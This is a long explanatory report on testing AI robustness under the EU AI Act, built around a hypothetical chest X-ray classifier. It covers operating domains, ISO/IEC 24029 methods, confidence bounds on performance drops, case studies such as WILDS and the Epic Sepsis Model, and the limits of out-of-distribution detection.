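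The conditions a system must withstand depend on the sector. A general standard cannot specify which scanner settings matter, how finely to divide patients by age, or which combinations of conditions are impossible. The aviation researchers could use equations of motion to identify impossible combinations, but the X-ray company has to ask radiographers. Such gaps are one reason Tamponi and colleagues want lists of perturbations for each domain. For systems that read CT scans, they mention scanner model, patient size and radiation dose as variations the system may have to withstand.

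Accident data are hard to replace in fields such as recruitment. A car crash leaves a damaged vehicle, a location and often a police report, so engineers can look for the conditions behind it. When recruitment software wrongly rejects a good applicant, the employer may never learn of the mistake, because it has no record of how that person would have performed. The provider could still list industries, languages and CV formats in the software's operating domain, but it would have little evidence about which of them trigger errors unless it ran experiments, for instance by having recruiters assess a random sample of rejected applicants without seeing the software's scores.

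### The incentive to draw the domain narrowly

A written domain makes tests possible, but the provider writes it. Suppose the classifier finds 85% of pneumonia cases on fixed scanners and 60% on portable ones, and that 30% of pneumonia patients have a portable scan. Overall sensitivity is 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 60% = 77.5%, which is below a threshold of 80%. If the provider removes portable scanners from the domain, the same software passes with 85%.

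Hospitals often use portable scanners for patients too ill to move. These patients now either go without the software or receive a result that the provider never had to justify. Using the software for them also exposes the hospital to legal risk, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use.

A narrow domain can be responsible. If the classifier does not work on portable images, it is better to exclude them than to claim that it does, and EASA expressly allows developers to restrict the detailed domain to conditions where the model meets its requirements. But in aviation, developers also document the broader operational domain, so an assessor can compare the two and ask what happens in conditions that only the broader one covers, for example whether a human or a conventional system takes over. An assessor cannot make this comparison when a provider documents only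 one domain.

The first protection is the Act's definition of intended purpose, which covers uses described in sales materials and statements. The company therefore cannot advertise the classifier for emergency departments and then exclude most of their scanners in the manual without contradicting itself. Vague advertising weakens this protection.

Article 3 defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or interaction with other systems, and Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate the resulting risks. If a hospital sends all its X-rays through the same network, staff will predictably run portable images through the classifier. The company must therefore manage the risk from those images, but it does not have to reach 80% sensitivity on them.

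Pouget and Zuhdi describe a fixed order for choosing measures in established safety sectors: make the product safe by design, then add protective measures, then inform the user. Article 9 follows a similar order. The X-ray company could have the software read the scanner model from the image file and reject images from unlisted machines. That would protect patients better than a sentence in the manual, provided the file names the scanner correctly. Software that detects unfamiliar images from their content could catch some of the images this check misses.

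Article 10 does more to stop a company from backing a broad claim with narrow data than to stop it from defining a narrow domain. The article ties representative data to the system's intended purpose, so a company that excludes portable scanners from that purpose no longer needs images from them.

A hospital can at least see the exclusion in the instructions for use, which under Article 13 must also cover the risks of foreseeable misuse. But it cannot tell from "not for portable scanners" how many of its patients the exclusion affects, or how much worse the software performs on them. A standard could require the provider to give a reason for each exclusion, estimate the share of patients it affects at a typical customer, and publish any results from outside the domain.

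Customers can also object to exclusions, since a product that excludes portable scanners is worth less to a hospital that relies on them. But it is difficult for the hospital to compare the operating domains of competing products if every provider describes scanners, patients and image quality in its own way. A standard format for the operating domain would let buyers see the exclusions before they sign a contract.

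## Measuring performance when the data change

Once the X-ray company has written down the conditions its classifier must withstand, it has to measure how well the classifier performs under them. The ISO/IEC 24029 series, on which JTC 21 may build, describes methods for measuring this in neural networks, the type of program behind most image and language systems. Following the series does not give the company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

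### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

Part 1, published in 2021, is an overview of existing methods and contains no requirements. CEN approved ISO/IEC's text as a European technical report in December 2023. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full international standard on formal methods. ISO prepared it with JTC 21. Part 3 will cover statistical methods, and ISO's draft is dated 8 December 2025. Voting on the draft has closed, a stage the Serbian catalogue dates to 28 April 2026, but ISO still lists Part 3 as under development, so the text may change before publication.

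In Part 1, ISO (2021) defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No test could establish that, so testers need a narrower goal. ISO/IEC reject "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" as too vague, because a network might meet that goal fully or not at all, depending on the inputs. But their replacement only adds that the inputs come from the same domain and refers to a list of metrics. It sets no threshold, so an assessor still could not decide whether a system had passed.

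Part 1 divides the methods into three families.

| | Statistical | Formal | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A reference test set, changed test sets, a metric and a threshold | A mathematical model of the network, a precise requirement and a range of inputs | The system in realistic use, with users or expert judges |
| Procedure | Measure performance on each set and compare | Check the requirement for every input in the range | Observe the system and judge its results |
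| Output | A measured drop and a decision | A proof, a counterexample or no conclusion | Observations and expert judgements |
| Main limit | Covers only conditions that the test data represent | Covers only ranges that someone can define mathematically | Another team may not be able to reproduce the result |

None of the three measures robustness as a whole. ISO/IEC describe them as partial indicators that an evaluator has to combine.

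Part 1 uses "sensitivity" in its medical sense, but Part 2 uses it in AESIA's sense of how much the output varies with the input. A requirement for "high sensitivity" could therefore mean two different things.

### Statistical methods

Statistical methods are the most common. The tester measures performance on a reference dataset and then on one or more datasets that represent the changed conditions. ISO's draft of Part 3 describes three kinds of data for this:

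- An ordinary test set, which the tester can alter automatically, for example by blurring the X-rays.
- Matched pairs that differ only in the property under test, such as X-rays of the same patient from a fixed and a portable scanner.
- Two separate sets, such as images from the training hospitals and images from a new one.

Only the third kind tests a move to a new hospital. The draft requires the property under test to be the main difference between the two sets, which is difficult because hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and diagnostic habits all at once. If the classifier does worse at the new hospital, the result doesn't show which of these differences caused the drop. Matched pairs can isolate the cause, but few patients are X-rayed on two different machines within a short time.

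Testers who understand a change well enough to simulate it can also count failures directly. For a language system, they might swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors and count how often the answer changes. Testers don't need the correct answers, because they only compare the outputs before and after the swap. The system passes if its failure rate is below a threshold. AESIA's test on false reports is similar.

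The draft requires providers to state whether they are testing robustness inside or outside the intended domain, but it is unclear which of these covers distribution shift. The draft counts differently distributed data as outside the domain, giving the example of a speech recogniser built for equal numbers of men and women when 80% of the speakers turn out to be men. Yet it defines "distribution-shift robustness" under the heading for robustness inside the domain. Two providers could therefore run the same test and report it under different headings.

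Some of the draft's other methods give only weak evidence of how a network will perform on new data. One treats consistently confident answers, measured as low entropy, as a sign of robustness. But a network that answered "healthy" with complete confidence to every X-ray would have an entropy of zero. Another is cross-validation, in which developers split their data into several parts, train on all but one and test on the part they left out. If they split the images at random, every part comes from the same hospitals and contains the same shortcuts. The models that Zech and colleagues trained on two hospitals would have passed such a test easily. Leaving out a whole hospital each time would be much more informative.

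### Formal methods

Formal methods prove a property for every input in a range, including untested inputs. The tester describes the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement precisely, and then uses a program to search for a proof or a counterexample.

The usual requirement is local robustness, which AESIA's guide also covers. In the formal version, the network f must give the same output for every input within distance ε of x:

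f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

For images, the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is often the largest change to any single pixel. Suppose a toy classifier looks at two pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, calculates the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ and raises an alarm if s is above 0.5. An image with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4 scores 0.8. If each pixel can change by up to ε, the lowest possible score is

2(0.6 − ε) − (0.4 + ε) = 0.8 − 3ε.

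This stays above 0.5 as long as ε is below 0.1, so a single calculation covers infinitely many images. If ε is 0.15, the property fails. The image with x₁ = 0.45 and x₂ = 0.55 is a counterexample because it scores 0.35.

Real networks have many layers, which makes the calculation harder. One technique, abstract interpretation, saves time by tracking a range of possible values through each layer, but the ranges can be too wide. Suppose two neurons always hold the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the ranges gives −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width can build up until the final range includes both "alarm" and "no alarm", which makes the result inconclusive even though no real input changes the answer. Exact solvers avoid this problem but take much longer on large networks. ISO singles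 out the self-attention layers of transformers, the design behind today's language models, as especially hard to verify.

Like AESIA's local tests, such a proof does not cover X-rays from a new hospital, because they show other people and differ at almost every pixel from those the company already has. Increasing ε does not solve this. An ε large enough to reach from one patient's X-ray to another's would also include X-rays of people with the opposite diagnosis, and a classifier that gave them all the same answer would be useless.

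Formal methods are more useful for small disturbances, such as the random noise that makes two images of the same patient slightly different. They also suit systems with a few meaningful inputs. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, engineers can define the valid altitudes and speeds and try to prove that a property holds for all of them.

### Empirical methods

Part 1 lists three empirical methods: field trials, a posteriori testing (judging outputs after the system has produced them) and benchmarking. In a field trial, people try a new system in its intended situations, perhaps with a restricted group of users. The X-ray company could run its classifier at a new hospital for three months without showing clinicians the scores, then compare the scores with the radiologists' final diagnoses.

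A field trial can reveal problems that a prepared dataset leaves out. For example, staff might select the wrong image view, or the result might arrive after the doctor has decided on treatment. But much of the assessment relies on judgement, so another team might reach a different result. ISO/IEC therefore consider it usually necessary to combine empirical and statistical methods. A short trial may also include too few cases of disease to support a statistical conclusion.

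### The performance drop and its confidence bound

A statistical shift test compares a metric M on reference data and on shifted data. The performance drop is

D = M_ref − M_new,

and the system passes if D is smaller than a tolerance chosen in advance. ISO's draft of Part 3 requires the provider to set the threshold before the assessment and to justify it, which matches Article 9 of the AI Act. But the rule for passing uses the measured drop alone and makes no allowance for chance. Part 1 is stricter on this point, since it includes "an appropriate statistical test" among the main elements of the method.

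Suppose a classifier finds 92% of pneumonia cases at the training hospitals. The company accepts a drop of up to eight percentage points, so the classifier must find at least 84% of cases at new hospitals. In one test it finds 352 of 400 cases, and in another 88 of 100. Both results are 88%, a drop of four points, so both pass under the draft's rule.

The smaller test is much weaker evidence, and a confidence bound shows by how much. A common choice for proportions is the Wilson bound. If p is the measured share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence, the lower bound is

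L = [p + z²/(2n) − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

If the company repeated the test many times with a valid method, about 95% of such bounds would lie below the true value. The provider passes only if L is at least 84%.

| Cases found | Measured sensitivity | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 352 of 400 | 88% | 85.1% | Pass |
| 88 of 100 | 88% | 81.6% | Fail |

The second classifier may be as good as the first, but the test has not shown that it is. With 100 cases, the second classifier would have to find at least 91 to pass.

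This calculation treats the reference figure of 92% as exact, although it also comes from a sample. To allow for both uncertainties, the company can put an upper bound on the drop:

U = D + z√(p_ref(1 − p_ref)/n_ref + p_new(1 − p_new)/n_new).

If the 92% came from 460 of 500 cases, U is 7.3 points for the larger test and 9.7 points for the smaller one. With a tolerance of eight points, the larger test again gives a pass and the smaller one a fail.

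The company can also work out in advance how many cases it needs. The Wilson bound reaches a threshold t exactly when

p − t ≥ z√(t(1 − t)/n).

For a measured sensitivity of 88% and a threshold of 84%, this gives at least 228 cases. But a classifier whose true sensitivity is 88% will sometimes score lower by chance. With 400 cases it has about a 70% chance of passing, and it needs about 650 for a 90% chance. At a hospital where 1% of X-rays show pneumonia, finding 650 cases means collecting about 65,000 images. The number falls quickly as the classifier's true sensitivity rises above the threshold, so a provider can reduce the testing needed by improving the classifier.

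A standard also has to specify how to calculate the bound, because different methods can give different results when samples are small. If a classifier finds all 11 cases in a sample, its Wilson bound is just over 80%. The exact method, used in the earlier Article 9 calculation that required 14 cases, gives 76%. A provider who could choose the formula after seeing the results could turn some failures into passes.

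None of these formulas is reliable unless the cases are independent. Two X-rays of the same patient are not, and patients at the same hospital share scanners and staff. Statisticians express this with the intraclass correlation ρ, roughly the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between hospitals. If each hospital supplies m cases, the effective sample size is about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

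Suppose the 400 cases came from four hospitals with 100 cases each. Even with ρ at 0.01, they carry about as much information as 201 independent cases, and the 88% result no longer passes. Adding hospitals therefore helps more than adding patients at the same hospitals. If all 400 cases came from one hospital, the bound would apply only to that hospital, however large the sample.

### What the drop is a drop from

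A measured drop in performance depends as much on the reference data as on the new data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues examine this problem in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with distribution shifts from real applications. Researchers often compare performance on new data with performance on held-back training data, but a gap between the two may arise because the new data are harder. One WILDS task is to find the heads of wheat plants in photographs. Heads are harder to pick out where wheat grows more densely, so a program might do worse there even if its developers had trained it on local photographs.

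Koh and colleagues recommend keeping the test data fixed where possible and changing the training data. For the X-ray classifier, the company would train a second model that includes some images from the new hospital, then test both models on other images from that hospital. If the second model also does badly, the images are probably difficult for any model of that design. This comparison requires many diagnosed cases from the new hospital, which few providers will have before a sale.

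The distinction helps the company find a remedy, but a missed diagnosis harms patients whichever explanation is right. A limit on the drop also favours systems that were poor to begin with. A classifier that finds 60% of cases at the old hospitals and 58% at the new one drops by only two percentage points. To protect patients, a requirement therefore needs to set a minimum level of performance at the new site as well as a maximum drop.

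The choice of metric can even determine whether performance appears to rise or fall when the data change. *Predictive model for daily risk alerts in sepsis patients in the ICU* (2025) tested a program that predicts which intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will die. The test used data on 417 patients from a large hospital, of whom 67 died, and 2,069 patients from MIMIC, a public database, of whom 1,192 died. From the hospital group to the MIMIC group, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 76.6%, while AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.84.

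The different death rates explain much of this. Predicting that every patient would survive would have been right for 83.9% of the first group, which is more accurate than the program was. In the second group, the best single prediction for all patients would have been right for only 57.6%. A provider that measured the drop in accuracy would conclude that the program did worse on the second group, although it was much better there at distinguishing patients who would die from those who would survive.

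### How averages hide failing groups

The result of 352 out of 400 could also hide a hospital where the classifier is unsafe:

| Hospital | Cases found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 of 100 | 95% |
| B | 94 of 100 | 94% |
| C | 93 of 100 | 93% |
| D | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| All | 352 of 400 | 88% |

The average result passes the test, but the classifier misses 30% of cases at hospital D. If its true sensitivity there were 88%, it would almost never miss this many by chance. The provider could find the problem by reporting each hospital's results separately.

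One task in the WILDS benchmark is to recognise toxic comments in a dataset of 448,000 online comments. A standard model was right 92.2% of the time on average, but only 56.0% of the time in the worst of the groups that Koh and colleagues defined by the demographic identities mentioned in the comments. Comments about a small group have little effect on the average, so a developer who looks only at the average can miss the failure.

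Reporting the worst group creates a different problem if the groups are small. Suppose a company divides 400 cases into 20 groups of 20, and the classifier's true sensitivity is 88% in every group. There is still about a 41% chance that at least one group will show 70% or less. A rule based on the lowest raw figure would therefore penalize providers for examining more groups. The standard could instead set a minimum number of cases per group and require a confidence bound adjusted for the number of groups. It would also have to name the groups in advance or give criteria for choosing them, because a provider can hide a weak group by merging it with a strong one.

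### A mathematical limit on the damage

A theorem does limit how much worse a system can become on new data. Suppose each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1, such as 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a mistake. Let P be the joint distribution of images and diagnoses at the old hospitals, Q the joint distribution at the new one, and R the average loss. Then

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + TV(P, Q).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound appears in *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), a paper on people who change their data to get a better decision from a classifier.

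*Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) defines the total variation (TV) distance as half the total absolute difference between P and Q. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, subtracting ½ from each puts them between −½ and ½ without changing the difference between the average losses under P and Q. That difference is therefore at most half the total absolute difference, which is the TV distance.

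For a small example, suppose X-rays are either clear or blurred, and the shares of each combination are as follows.

| | Old hospitals | New hospital | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, pneumonia | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Clear, healthy | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Blurred, pneumonia | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Blurred, healthy | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

The differences add up to 40 points, so the total variation distance is 0.2 and the error rate can rise by at most 20 points. A classifier that was right about every clear image and wrong about every blurred one would reach this limit, because its error rate would rise from 20% to 40%.

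In other cases the bound is far above the actual error rate. Take the earlier classifier that flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. If only the pneumonia rate changes, from Mount Sinai's 34.2% to Indiana's 1.0%, the distance is 0.332. The bound allows the error rate to rise from 10% to 43%, but the actual rate stays at 10%. The share of alarms that are correct still falls from about 82% to 8%. The bound does not prevent this because it limits the average loss over all patients, not the error rate among those who receive an alarm.

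The company can use the bound as a guarantee only if it knows that the distance is small, which it cannot establish in practice for images or text. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256 to the power of 50,176 possible values. Two collections of X-rays will normally have no image in common, even if both come from the same hospital, so a direct count would put the distance at 1. The same is true of CVs, since hardly any two have identical wording. No method can accurately estimate the distance from a realistic sample without strong assumptions about the distributions. The company would also need diagnoses from the new hospital, because the distance includes changes in P(y|x), the probability of a diagnosis given the image.

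Showing that the distance is large is much easier. If a program can tell which of two hospitals an image came from with accuracy a, on equal numbers of images from each, the distance is at least 2a − 1. Zech and colleagues' network identified the hospital more than 99.9% of the time. At that accuracy for both hospitals, the distance is at least 0.998, and the theorem allows almost any error rate. Small marks and scanner settings that matter little for diagnosis can still make two hospitals' images easy to tell apart.

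Researchers have developed coarser distances that count only the differences a chosen family of classifiers can detect, and these can be estimated from samples. But the corresponding bound has an extra term for how well a single classifier could do at both hospitals, and estimating that term again requires diagnoses from the new hospital.

Other guarantees have the same problem. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes how to choose a cut-off that keeps the expected loss below a chosen level. Under an arbitrary shift, its guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on the total variation distance. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues examine a common correction that gives more weight to training examples resembling the new, unlabelled data. They prove that this correction can greatly improve performance on one task and seriously harm it on another,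 even when the two tasks look identical in the available data. A provider therefore cannot use unlabelled X-rays alone to show that its classifier works at a new hospital.

### Laboratory tests and the field

The WILDS results show how large the losses can be. Koh and colleagues trained standard models and measured their accuracy before and after a realistic change. Five of the ten tasks were:

| Task | Change | Reference accuracy | Accuracy after change |
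|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue images | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Recognise toxic comments | Worst group instead of average | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Find wheat heads in photographs | New locations | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classify land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Complete computer code | New code collections | 75.4% | 67.9% |

For the tumour task, the reference images came from the training hospitals, so harder images at the new hospital may account for part of the gap. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied across repeated training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. A test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, and a company that retrains its classifier needs to test it again.

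For WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large performance drops and left out several real shifts that had little effect, including one between driving images from different places. WILDS therefore shows that severe failures happen, but not how common they are. Its models date from 2020 and are far behind current ones, but in 2025 Rafferty and Rajan still found substantial performance losses between chest X-ray collections.

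The benchmark also gives reasons to doubt that testing only with artificial changes is enough. Koh and colleagues cite studies in which models that withstood corrupted images still did badly on new datasets. Artificial tests can be informative about the specific change they imitate, and training with added blur did improve results on real blurry photographs, but a good result on blurred X-rays is not evidence of how a model will perform at a new hospital.

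The other shortcut is to rely on a training method that is supposed to make models robust. Koh and colleagues tested three such methods and found no improvement on most tasks. One method raised accuracy in the worst-performing group of comments from 56.0% to 70.0%, but another lowered accuracy on the tumour task from 70.3% to 59.5%. A clause that only required providers to use a recognised robustness technique could therefore make some systems worse.

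The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known case of a product that performed substantially worse in the field than its developer had reported. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, sold it to hundreds of hospitals to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63.

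Both new patients and different ways of identifying sepsis contributed to the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the research team considered imprecise. Epic replied that a higher cut-off would suit doctors and nurses because it would produce fewer false alarms. That may be true, but changing the cut-off could not have raised the AUC of 0.63, because AUC covers all possible cut-offs.

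A product that performs poorly at one site may perform better elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the first version's AUCs in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A provider free to choose among these hospitals for its shift test could have passed or failed almost any threshold.

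Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, starting when each began using it. AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests at three sites, and the second version outperformed the first at every site. This time the developer's tests predicted the AUC fairly well. However, each health system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients, so the study doesn't show how the model performs at a new hospital without that adjustment.

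Epic's AUC figures could not tell a hospital which cut-off to use. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the cut-off at these scores out of 100:

| Health system | AUC | Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

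If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off, it would have missed more cases. Chapagai and colleagues found the same problem with chest X-rays: the model still ranked patients well at Stanford, but the cut-off from the training hospital failed there. A provider should test the cut-off that hospitals will actually use, or require each hospital to set its own with local data before relying on the alarms.

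These figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The exclusion is medically reasonable, but a buyer who saw only the headline figure would expect more protection than the model gives.

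Sensitivity also depends on how predictions are counted. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but the 60% is the share of hospital stays with sepsis in which at least one alarm came before sepsis began. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, sensitivity at the same cut-offs was between 25% and 44%, and only 2% to 4% of alarms were correct. A requirement of "60% sensitivity" could refer to either calculation, so it needs to state what counts as one prediction and how soon sepsis must follow for that prediction to be correct.

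Field data can also mislead, because a system in use can change the outcomes that researchers use to judge it. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that are part of the study's definition of sepsis, which would make the alarm look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version came into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. A silent trial would avoid the problem, but the hospitals already depended on sepsis alarms and could not switch them off for a study.

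## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and monitoring after release

Tests before release cover only the conditions that a provider has thought of and can sample. A second safeguard is to detect when a system in use has left its operating domain and act before anyone is harmed. In its robustness guide, AESIA expects high-risk systems to be able to detect when this happens. The X-ray company would need a program that checks whether each incoming image falls within the operating domain, and a plan for monitoring the classifier's performance over the years.

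### How detectors work

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is and raises an alarm when the score passes a cut-off. The cheapest detectors use the classifier's own confidence. A classifier that chooses between several diagnoses gives each one a probability, and the detector looks at the largest:

s(x) = max_k p(y = k | x).

If even the largest probability is low, the detector treats the image as unfamiliar.

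Other detectors measure distance in feature space. They compare an image's features, z, with those of the training images for each diagnosis k, which have mean μ_k and a shared covariance matrix Σ:

d(x) = min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. With a single feature, it is the square of the number of standard deviations from the nearest mean. If the nearest mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, an image with a value of 16 is 3 standard deviations away and scores 9.

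A detector can also model the images directly, without using the classifier. A density model estimates how probable an image is, given the training images. An autoencoder compresses each image and then rebuilds it. Since it was trained only on familiar images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector uses the size of the error as its score.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that none of these scores measures unfamiliarity itself. Low confidence means that the classifier does not clearly favour one of its known classes, so a classifier trained to separate cats from dogs may still be confident about an aeroplane. Feature distance fails when training did not require the network to learn the relevant features. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used feature distance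 to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network had not learned the features that distinguish dogs from cats. Density models have sometimes assigned higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's AUC (usually called AUROC in this field) is the probability that it scores a random unfamiliar image higher than a random familiar one. Researchers also report FPR95, an error rate at a single cut-off, which can mean the share of familiar images that cause false alarms when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. But *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. A standard that required "FPR95 below 10%" would have to define the term.

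A hospital can't work out from either version how many alarms will be correct, because that also depends on the base rate, as it did with pneumonia. Suppose 1% of 10,000 X-rays are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of these and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest.

| | Images | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct. At a hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day, staff would deal with about twelve alarms daily, two of them correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 1%.

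### Benchmark results

Real detectors often do much worse than this example. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on tissue images, surgical video and brain scans. On unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones, average AUC ranged from 0.45 to 0.96, and was 0.53 for the basic confidence score. When the classifier identified a grasper in the surgical video, its average confidence was 79% on familiar images and 94% on unfamiliar images from robotic operations on pigs.

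The top-scoring detector, MDSEns, combines feature distances from many layers of the network. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that it mainly picked up differences in image appearance, such as those between scanners, and did far worse when only the type of cell had changed. On photographs clearly unlike the training set, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists an average AUC of 0.68 for MDSEns and 0.85 for the basic confidence score, using one common network for the comparison. A standard that prescribed one detector for all systems would therefore harm some of them.

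The type of shift matters as much as the detector. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports these averages for a density-based detector on brain scans:

| What changed | AUC |
|---|---|
| Organ | 1.00 |
| Imaging method | 0.94 |
| Image quality or processing | 0.91 |
| Patient population | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis | 0.68 |

The detector perfectly identified scans that did not show a brain, but hospital staff would probably notice that mistake too. It was worse at detecting the changes that most resemble a move to a new hospital. Within the population category, AUC was 0.81 for children's scans but 0.60 for a dataset from Africa. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in photographs, where detectors added to a finished classifier were close to random on small covariate shifts and reached an AUC of about 0.75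 on larger ones.

Rozumnyi and colleagues built a particularly hard test from 655 photographs that ImageNet, a standard image collection, had wrongly assigned to one of its 1,000 categories. Every combination of model and detector accepted at least 51% of them when the cut-off was set to pass 95% of familiar images. If 1% of inputs were unfamiliar and the detector accepted 51% of those, about 9% of its alarms would be correct. These photographs had already fooled human checkers, so the result is closer to a worst case than to an average one.

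Researchers also disagree about what a detector should detect. Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to recognise images from a new scanner. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) counts an alarm on such images as a mistake if they otherwise belong to the intended group. One version of its detector wrongly rejected 9% of scans from GE machines and 10% from Siemens machines when the developers had left out that manufacturer. Before the X-ray company can count false alarms, its operating domain has to specify whether images from new scanners are included.

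### What theory rules out

Some errors will remain however good the detectors become. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked whether an algorithm that trains only on familiar data can learn to reject every kind of unfamiliar data. They measured its risk as

R_α = (1 − α)R_in + αR_out,

where R_in is the average loss on familiar inputs, R_out the average loss on unfamiliar ones and α the share of unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable if, as the training set grows, the risk approaches the lowest achievable level in every situation under consideration.

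Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable without limits on which situations can occur. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look alike. If the classifier is for adults only, for example, an X-ray of a 17-year-old can look just like one of an 18-year-old. The best decision about such an image depends on how many minors the hospital X-rays, which can't be learned from training images of adults.

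Detection can fail even without overlap. Suppose no training image came from a portable scanner. Portable images might lie outside the domain, or they might belong to it and the company happened not to collect any. The training set is identical in both cases, so the detector classifies portable images the same way and is wrong in one of them. Fang and colleagues showed that, for a common type of neural network, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that this helps little in practice.

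In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the impossibility results to AUC, so using a metric that needs no cut-off does not avoid the problem. They also identified conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when unfamiliar images clearly differ in both content and style, and concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

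Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. If a gap of more than τ always separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, a detector can safely accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. With enough examples, it will accept nearly all familiar inputs. But the number needed may depend on the data, unless the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, so a standard could not always set a sufficient number in advance.

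Both results make the written operating domain more important. If the domain excludes portable scanners, a simple check of the image file can enforce that limit without inferring the scanner type from the pixels.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A model can still classify an unfamiliar image correctly. In the surgical video that Gutbrod and colleagues used, smoke made images unusual, but it often drifted through parts of the picture that contained no instruments, so it may have had little effect on a classifier that identifies instruments. Rejecting every smoky image would discard many correct answers.

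Classifiers can also give wrong answers on familiar images, and even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not catch those errors. When Chapagai and colleagues tested one of their X-ray classifiers at the hospital that supplied its training data, 64% of its positive findings were false.

Predicting errors is therefore a separate task. The best single signal in most of the tests was the margin, the distance between the classifier's score and its cut-off. Its AUC for separating true from false positives was at most 0.69. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of positives with the largest margins would have reduced the share of false positives from 57% to 42%, but discarded about a third of the true positives.

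### Stopping safely

Recital 75 mentions safe interruption and Article 15 mentions fail-safe plans, but neither defines what counts as safe. If the X-ray classifier moves urgent cases to the front of a queue, an image without a score could end up at the back. The software should give that image a fixed place in the queue and show the radiologist why the score is missing.

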